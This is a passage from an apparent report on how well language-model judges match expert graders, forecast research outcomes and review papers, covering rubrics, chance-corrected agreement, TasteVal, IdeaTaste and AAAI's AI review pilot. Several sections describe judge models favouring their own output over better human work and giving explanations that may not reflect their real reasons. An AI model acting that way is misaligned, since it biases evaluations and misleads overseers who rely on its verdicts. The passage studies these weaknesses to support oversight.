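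The scores may be biased, because GPT-4o wrote the guides and also marked the replies. If it overvalues praise, it would recommend praise in the guide and then give novices higher scores for following it. In the separate test, it also scored its own replies 0.68 points higher than the expert teachers' replies. Grok, a model from another developer, gave a similar pattern of scores, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o was favouring its own work but does not rule out a bias that the two models share.

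The team also had eight experienced tutors mark 40 of the replies, six tutors to each reply. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the tutors' average at 0.87 for caring and 0.62 for usefulness. The tutors' averages for usefulness had a reliability of 0.82, so by the same formula as before, one more tutor's scores should correlate with them at about 0.6. GPT-4o therefore marked usefulness about as well as another tutor would have, and it marked caring considerably better. The samples are small, and most of the replies came from GPT-4o itself.

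None of the pupils saw the new replies. GPT-4o and the tutors scored how helpful a reply looked, so the scores don't measure whether a child who reads "Great job" after a wrong answer goes on to find the mistake.

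## Controlled comparisons of model grades with expert grades

GPT-4o marked the usefulness of the tutoring replies about as well as another tutor would have. Researchers have also had people and a model grade the same items in medicine, law, mathematics, software and office work. In some of these studies, the model agrees with experts as closely as experts agree with one another, and in others it agrees much less closely. Part of the difference seems to come from what the model receives along with the work.

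### How a model judge works

Most model judges are ordinary language models prompted to grade work. In pairwise grading, the model sees two pieces of work and picks the better one. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which asks the model to compare two answers on qualities such as accuracy and depth, briefly explain its choice, and print a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also asks the model to ignore the answers' order and length, since both can sway model judges.

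In absolute grading, the model scores one piece of work at a time, often with something to compare it with. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the model a reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct. The model scores the work 0 if it doesn't match the reference, 2 if it matches partially and 4 if it matches exactly. A separate prompt shows the two texts in the opposite order, and the final score is the average of the two results.

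A rubric splits the grade into separate criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. An answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The model judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible points.

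### Why 80% agreement can mean little

Suppose an expert and a model each check 100 safety reports. Each approves 90 and rejects 10, and they agree on 80. The 20 disagreements must then be 10 reports that only the model rejected and 10 that only the expert rejected. So despite 80% agreement, the model approved every report the expert rejected, a miss rate of 100%.

If each had approved nine reports in ten at random, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

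κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11, slightly worse than the 0 expected from guessing. Perfect agreement would give 1. If both had approved half of the reports, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a κ of 0.6.

For marks on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a difference of three marks counts nine times as heavily as a difference of one. The HealthBench studies use macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. F1 for a verdict, such as "approve", is twice the number of items on which both graders gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. In the example, F1 is 0.89 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so macro-F1 is 0.44. A grader who guesses, but uses each verdict as often as the expert does,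 scores about 0.5, so a macro-F1 of 0.7 is only about 0.2 above guessing.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. Corrected for chance agreement, the paper's figures give a kappa of about 0.74. The model passed 3% of the answers that the humans marked wrong and failed 15% of those they marked right, for instance when an answer was accurate but underspecified. The human raters, two of the paper's authors, reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other without specialised legal knowledge, because they had the official answers and the relevant documents. So the model did well at comparing answers with official ones, a task that doesn't require legal expertise.

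### Professional work and medical advice

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations, in fields including law, nursing and engineering. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The team then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

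That five-point gap understates the difference between the grader and a second professional. The measure gives half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's improvement over that baseline is at most about three quarters of a second professional's. The setting also favoured the grader, because GDPval leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, and the agreement figures leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably.

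The older *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found wider gaps between a model's choices and those of dietitians and mental health specialists when each chose the better of two answers. Telling the model to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by only 4%.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians was 0.709, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. Agnoli and colleagues repeated this comparison on 3,000 graded examples, and *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated it with a different model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, tested its graders on 52 of the original English conversations. *PRBench* (2025) compared models with pairs of experts on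 rubrics for legal and financial questions.

| What the graders judged | Measure | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better work overall, 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Raw agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Better answer overall, dietetics (the 2024 study) | Raw agreement | 64% | 75% |
| Better answer overall, mental health (the 2024 study) | Raw agreement | 60% | 72% |
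| HealthBench criteria, GPT-4.1 (Agnoli and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench criteria, Gemma-4-31B (*MeditronFO*) | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| HealthBench criteria, 52 conversations (*JHealthBench-L*) | Macro-F1 | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |
| Legal and financial criteria, GPT-4.1 (*PRBench*) | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |

Models mostly match experts when they apply criteria that experts wrote, but fall short when they have to pick the better piece of work overall. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the rubrics cause this difference. The result from *JHealthBench-L* doesn't fit the pattern, though it is based on 52 conversations, compared with 3,671 in *MeditronFO*. In *PRBench*, experts score slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on macro-F1 (0.813 against 0.802) but not on kappa, so the two perform about equally well.

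Matching physicians on this test is also a modest achievement, because a macro-F1 of 0.68 is closer to guessing than to perfect agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The large rerun in *MeditronFO* covered only consensus criteria. Gemma and GPT-4.1 match physicians about equally well on those, but Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

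### Whose judgment a rubric applies

Physicians weighed faults against merits when they wrote HealthBench's rubric. They decided, for example, that advising a double dose of warfarin is dangerous and that an answer should lose 8 points for it. A judge using the rubric only has to recognise that advice in whatever words the answer uses, which is closer to careful reading than to medicine. This can't be trivial, or physicians would agree more often about which answers meet the criteria.

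Putting such standards into words can take experts a lot of work. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) describes how four legal experts prepared guidelines for assessing which passages of a case point to a human rights violation. They labelled three court decisions separately, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process in three more rounds with four, two and three new decisions. Among other things, they had to agree on what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. In Collins's terms, they turned some of their relational tacit knowledge into text. A model given the finished guidelines benefits from those discussions.

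A rubric also limits what the judge looks for. About 30% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used describe content to avoid, and many of these cover a particular mistake that a physician anticipated. A dangerous mistake that nobody anticipated may leave an answer's score unchanged, unless a general criterion happens to cover it.

*EvidenceAgentBench* bases its reference answers on published systematic reviews instead of one physician's view. These reviews are probably a better authority on whether a treatment works, but the model is still applying a judgment that other people reached.

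### Solving a problem and grading it

Researchers can use mathematical proofs to compare how well a model solves problems with how well it grades other solutions to them. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 30 hard problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts graded the proofs the models wrote. Five of the models also sorted 1,000 other proofs for the same problems into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without seeing a reference solution. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

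| Model | Marks for its own proofs | Proofs it put in the right category | Average grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (contest version) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

The best solver put half of the proofs in the wrong category, and o3, which earned only a fifth of the marks for its own proofs, chose the right category most often. Solving and grading are different skills. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models and more advanced mathematics. It found that models that were better at writing proofs were not consistently better at checking them, and that models missed critical errors in the proofs they checked.

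The table compares averages across models, so it doesn't show that a judge can grade a proof equally well whether or not it could have found one. A better test would compare how well a single judge grades proofs for problems it can solve and for problems it can't. The 1,000 proofs also came from Google's internal models, so the three Gemini judges were grading proofs from related models, which may have affected their grades.

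The same paper also reports a much better result, from a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro that had the reference solutions and marking guidelines. The average scores it gave 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.93 on the hard problems. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors, so a grader like this can show which model writes better proofs and still be unreliable on any one proof. This matters because an overseer usually has one proof to approve or reject. Luong and colleagues noticed that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct solutions that took an unusual route. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) also found high consistency between automatic scores and blind expert scores on this benchmark, for full runs of two Gemini models.

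In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference helps by planting errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and their agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.76. Agreement between the models and the experts stayed below 0.70 even when the models had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without these, the best model reached 0.53, since it had to work out a correct solution as well as grade the attempt.

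The average gain from having the reference solution and marking scheme was only 0.06, however, and some small models did better without them because they could not follow the solution. The team had also designed the errors to match deductions in the scheme, which should make it more useful than it would be for natural mistakes. Even with the scheme, three of the four models for which the paper gives full results (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B) gave between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many on average.

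Part of the shortfall comes from how researchers ask for the grade. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa was 0.46 with the best ordinary prompt and a majority vote over 16 attempts, and 0.63 with this method. The model could already grade better than a simple request for a mark had shown. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but the human ceiling of 0.76 is still a useful target.

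Models can sometimes write the rubric instead of experts. In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), models derived a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions, and this brought their grades closer to the human ones. In research-level mathematics, an evaluation pipeline in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) raised agreement with human evaluation of mathematical code from 54.2% to 63.3%. It also reduced a model's wrong acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5.

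Olympiad problems have reference solutions because someone solved them before the contest. Ospanov and colleagues point out that new theorems under peer review do not. The 0.53 that models reached without a reference is therefore the more relevant figure for most work that needs an expert overseer. It comes from 48 contest proofs, which have one agreed standard of correctness.

### Items on which people agree

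Even without a reference, some qualities are easier to check than others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated every answer. On task quality, which covered whether an answer met verifiable requirements, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model's scores and a person's, and 0.474 between two people's, so the models reached 88% of the human level. On two rubrics that were more subjective, they reached only 58% (how acceptable the language was) and 66% (whether the answer made things up).

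The human raters agreed only weakly, at 0.364, on the second of these, whether an answer invents facts. Calling that subjective is odd, since it ought to be checkable. The raters were not necessarily specialists, so the 88% is a comparison with ordinary careful readers. A perfect judge of task quality would have correlated with each rater at √0.474, or about 0.69, by the formula for a judge that knows the true quality. The models' correlation was much lower, at 0.418.

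If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the models with the average of the three raters, agreement on task quality would have been 0.519, which would have seemed better than the human level of 0.474. But an average is easier to agree with than one person's score because it contains less noise. The fair comparison is between the models' agreement with the average and how well one person agrees with the average of the others.

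*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) applied this correction to three earlier studies of software, in which people had rated summaries of code, the messages that programmers attach to their changes, and the readability of short programs. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last three columns show agreement with the median of a panel.

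| What people rated | People with one another | One person with the rest of the panel | Best judge in the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary of Java code is adequate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| How well a message describes a change | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| How well a message gives the reason for a change | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| How readable a program is | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

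In the last two rows, the original judge beats people on the first column of figures and loses to them on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer than the original judges, which include GPT-4, but did worse than they did in both rows. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no consistent improvement either. This is surprising given how much better newer models are at writing software. It may be partly because the researchers reused prompts chosen for the older models. The raters, who included students and volunteers, also set a low standard of expertise, so a better judge of code might agree with them less.

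He and colleagues then separated the items on which raters agreed from those on which they did not. On the code summaries that split the raters three ways, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating at 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was about zero. Choosing items because certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will score poorly and that any other rater will look good by comparison, so this lead doesn't show that the model judges disputed summaries better than people do. When the team put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters to pick out the disputed summaries, the human had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries.

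Comparing GPT-4 with human raters only on items where the raters were unanimous puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the raters' agreement there is perfect by construction. So the team also had some raters pick out the clear commit messages and tested a different rater on them. That rater's agreement with the others was 0.93 on how well a message described the change and 0.76 on how well it gave the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so its disagreements with people can't all be differences of taste on unclear cases.

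### Position, familiarity and a judge's own work

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) lists several biases in its review of earlier research. Judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in a comparison. They also recognise and favour their own text, and later work has linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, not just to which model family produced it. Collins had a similar problem when he marked his own answers on gravitational waves.

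*Judge's Verdict* grades answers in both orders and averages the results, which deals with position bias fairly well. Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. GDPval's GPT-5-based grader agreed less well with professionals about work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, though lower agreement does not by itself show that the grader scored those models too high. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported more direct evidence of self-preference, finding that models preferred their own output to better human work.

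For an overseer this is worse than random error of the same size. If a laboratory uses one model both to write reports and to choose between those reports and its staff's, the model can repeatedly choose its own weaker reports over better ones. Using a judge from another developer should help, but it can't remove preferences that models share. In the study of Indian languages, the five judges came from five developers, and on task quality their scores correlated more with one another's (0.530) than with people's (0.418). Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining more judges brought the result closer to what the models had in common, not to what people thought.

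## Forecasts and experiment choices scored against results

Agreement with experts cannot show that a judge is better than they are. When a model disagrees with a specialist, its score drops by the same amount whether the model made a mistake or the specialist missed something. Comparing both verdicts with what later happened can distinguish these cases, as long as someone recorded the outcome and it was predictable.

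### When experience teaches judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses get theirs right. In their 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert, though they had expected to disagree. The environment has to be regular enough that something the expert can observe helps to predict what happens next. The expert also needs a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

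Nurses in intensive care units for newborns get feedback on their judgments and can learn from it. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback but have little to learn from it, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

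Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. A funding committee could be misled in a similar but milder way if its money makes mediocre projects succeed.

A model that learns only to imitate an expert can still outperform that expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's diagnoses and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because people judge the same information differently on different days. But a formula also repeats any mistake that its clinician makes every time.

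Experts can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Companies often test two versions of a web page on different visitors to see which sells more. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners to predict the winners of such tests. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.53, but their agreement with the results was about zero. Model judges with different prompts or underlying models agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88, but with the results at only about 0.2. Dooskin suspects that people and models have absorbed the same folk wisdom about web pages.

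Dooskin's company sells this kind of prediction, which makes a mostly negative result more believable. The company promotes a version that answers only when the model's repeated votes agree. On tests held back for a final check, this version's 33 unanimous verdicts were no more accurate than chance. An earlier run on 31 of the same tests gave matching verdicts on all of them, so a model's verdicts can be fully consistent between runs without being accurate.

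### Which of two ideas will work

BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test, was an early attempt to score models against scientific results. Each item paired a published abstract with a copy whose findings a language model had altered, and the task was to pick the original. Language models reportedly surpassed human experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as easy, since even a small model with some extra training gets more than 80% right. The task is also not quite forecasting, because both versions state a result and the judge only has to notice which one fits the rest of the abstract.

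Wen and colleagues gave a judge two methods from the same AI paper, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, without showing the results, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They collected 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Their base model, GPT-4.1, was trained on text up to June 2024, and each test pair included at least one idea published after that. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the test pairs. After training on the outcomes of the training pairs, and with a tool that searched earlier papers, it was right on 77%.

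The model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the right idea both times. The paper describes GPT-4.1's 52% as coin-tossing, but a judge who tossed a new coin each time would score 25% under this rule. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of those. So it may have had some skill before the extra training, and part of the improvement may come from steadier answers.

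Authors usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could score well by choosing whichever idea seemed newer. The team checked for this and found similar accuracy when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference to accuracy.

To compare the system with people, the team recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, and tested them on 45 pairs. The panels' majority verdicts were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The margin of error on the system's score is about 14 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.644 × 0.356 / 45)), so its true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. If the system and the panels were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, a gap of seven or more pairs would still occur about one time in six.

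Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between conference reviewers. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to decide it. The team also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and these five scored 60%. Even that could be luck, since with nine pairs per topic the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69%. The experts mostly knew their topics, and 68% had published on them, but after about nine minutes' thought they showed no sign of being able to predict which method would win.

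The system got 21 of 33 pairs from unpublished projects right, or 63.6%. No model could have read about these projects, so this is the paper's cleanest test of forecasting. It is also the smallest, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

Training the model on outcomes alone raised its accuracy to 77%, while training it on its own written explanations, keeping only those that had led to the right answer, left accuracy at 48%. The model had learned something that its explanations did not capture, much as the nurses had. This is a problem for oversight because an author whose idea the model rejects will want to know why, and the model's explanation may not give the real reason.

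In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) obtained similar results with a model small enough to run on modest hardware. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,600 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. It scored 77.1% on their test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. However, their training and test ideas came from the same years, so the score measures judgment about a familiar period more than forecasting. A version that also wrote out its reasoning scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis or the properties of molecules, no version reached 50%.

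That version's explanations were not much use. They became shorter during training and were often superficial, for instance calling the preferred idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Another version, trained with slightly different methods, kept its explanations coherent and was right on 71% of the team's own test pairs. Coherent explanations are easier to discuss with an author, but they may not be the real basis for the verdict.

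### Knowing which predictions to trust

Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology are harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions built from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the apparatus, conditions and measurements, and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice, numerical or written answer. Models from late 2025 and earlier answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

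The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. At most a quarter of the experts' answers can be in the group with 80% accuracy, or their average would be higher than 20%, but those are the answers a laboratory could act on.

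Kahneman and Klein distrust confidence as a guide to accuracy, except in people whose work gives them clear feedback, such as weather forecasters and engineers. Experimental scientists may belong in that group. For a reviewer, deferring includes saying when nobody can know a result without running the experiment, and on this evidence the models did that badly.

The models also had trouble producing relevant background information. They were about 3 points more accurate on average when given background that experts had selected, but often less accurate when they used background they had written themselves. Other models had the same trouble when listing what abstract words bring to mind.

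### Choosing experiments without writing the code

Unlike a forecaster, who gets one guess, a researcher can use the result of each experiment to choose the next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests this part of research taste, which is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what to conclude from results. The benchmark fixes the problem and measures how well a model or a person chooses experiments and learns from them.

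Good experiment choices are hard to separate from good programming, so the benchmark gives the two jobs to different participants. The "Researcher", the model or person being tested, reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A monitoring model rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions open. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the program, runs it and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. The Researcher never sees the code. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models, or 120 hours have passed in total.

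The eight tasks are secret, but the paper describes an example task that the team did not use. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million for training a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how much low-quality text to filter out, and which of these questions to test first.

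Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, using the same Coder but no AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt became the standard, which is harder to meet than a typical expert's performance.

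The main measure is the compute multiplier. For one model run and the expert's run on the same task, it is

*M* = (hours the expert needed to reach score *s*) / (hours the model needed to reach score *s*)

where *s* is the lower of their two final scores, and whoever finished with that score counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, *M* is 40/20 = 2. If the expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours, *M* is 10/40 = 0.25. The team took the geometric mean over six runs of each task and then over tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. They compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 first and converted the result to the expert scale, because a direct comparison ignores how far a model goes beyond the expert's score.

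The last column of the table ignores time. It sets a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the best expert's final score at 1.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
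| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore better than the best experts on these tasks, though possibly by only 15%. The intervals for the next three models include 1, so those models may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. The improvement over GPT-5 is too large for these doubts to matter. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

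Fable 5.1 still rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness that should matter to a reviewer. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. None of the 540 model solutions the team classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

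Jaffe and Sherburn caution that they deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easy checking. Scoring a solution typically took less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method from the models in four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores, and their performance might have fallen just as much without them.

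The benchmark also includes a forecasting test, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and predicted each experiment's score. Their accuracy was about halfway between what you would get by assuming the last score would repeat and the best that random variation allows. So a model can be better than experts at choosing experiments without great foresight if results soon come back to correct its bad choices, but an editor who has to accept or reject a proposal gets no such correction.

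### Proposals set against a year of published research

Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models a much more open task in *IdeaTaste* (November 2026). They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature from four areas of computer science published by the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. As a human standard, they measured how closely those papers resembled one another.

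The proposals reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than the papers' methods or research plans. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them up to the human level.

A low match could mean that the models had found good directions that people had overlooked. To check, 11 reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the papers 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that resembled no paper scored lowest, at 47. The difference in presentation scores was much smaller, 63 against 58.

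These ratings are better evidence than the matching scores. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas but received the lowest ratings, perhaps because vague proposals match more papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. The comparison still favours the papers, because researchers can drop a plan before publication if its experiments fail, while nobody had tried the models' proposals. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were by AI, which may have influenced their ratings.

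None of the six models took part in TasteVal, and several are small or inexpensive, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They also test different things. The Researcher in TasteVal gets a number within hours that shows whether an idea worked, while the model in *IdeaTaste* has to commit to a problem and a method with no result to learn from, and is judged against what other researchers chose to do. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, make the same point about open-ended research, where someone has to choose a direction before there is any objective to check it against. They compared models' choices with the future work that authors had proposed, and found that the models shared some preferences that the authors did not.

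### What gets recorded

AI research is unusually easy to learn from because its papers compare several methods on the same benchmarks and report the losing scores as well as the winning ones. A developer can therefore collect thousands of ideas with their outcomes. Training on these examples was enough for a model to learn to predict which of two methods would win, at least on the larger test. Specialists who had read the same literature had not learned to do this.

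Having many known outcomes isn't always enough to improve predictions. Dooskin had hundreds of web-page tests, but a larger model, new prompts and statistics on which kinds of change usually win did not improve the predictions. Perhaps a screenshot doesn't contain enough information to predict what shoppers will do. Teaching may fall somewhere in the middle. In *Edustories* (2026), experts predicted the outcomes of real classroom cases with 57% to 64% accuracy, and models with 46% to 58%.

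Citations can substitute for results where results are scarce. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on which papers attracted more citations, and it also worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not seen. Training on citations teaches a model what a community will find interesting, which is a large part of what an editor wants to know, but it doesn't teach the model to recognize when the community is wrong.

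Records are thinnest where results come slowly, cases are rare, or only some outcomes are recorded. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts learn about their long-term mistakes late and ambiguously, if at all. Laboratories seldom publish failed experiments. The NIH used to destroy its reviewers' scores, and a funder that kept them would still need to track what happened to the proposals it rejected. Few countries can afford gravitational-wave detectors, so even a complete archive would hold only a handful of cases.

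## Field evidence from AI-assisted peer review

The largest AI conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers a year and struggle to find enough experienced reviewers, which makes it tempting to use models as reviewers. Some of these conferences also publish their reviews and decisions, so they are unusually good places to study model reviewers.

### One AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. It also gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

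The reviewer was GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. It misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the team also gave it a text version with the mathematics written out. The model then examined each paper in five stages, and at each stage it could see what it had found earlier:

- story: whether the paper fills a real gap and its evidence supports its main claim;
- presentation: whether a researcher could follow it;
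- evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate, with the option of running code;
- correctness: whether the equations, proofs and algorithms hold up, again with the option of running code;
- significance: how the work compares with related research, which the model looked up on the web.

Next, the model combined its findings into a draft review. It checked the draft against the paper, listed unsupported claims and unclear citations, and wrote a final version. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the team inspected the ones it flagged. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

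Invented references, a common fault of older models, were rare. The team checked 1,356 citations in 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. However, the model was instructed to disregard preprints when judging significance. AI researchers usually post preprints months before formal publication, so the model compared new papers with slightly outdated literature.

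Each AI review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation. It appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first round, and senior committee members could use it when they chose which papers to advance. If a paper advanced, its authors could reply to the AI review. Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show whether the AI reviews changed which papers got in.

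### What authors and reviewers thought of it

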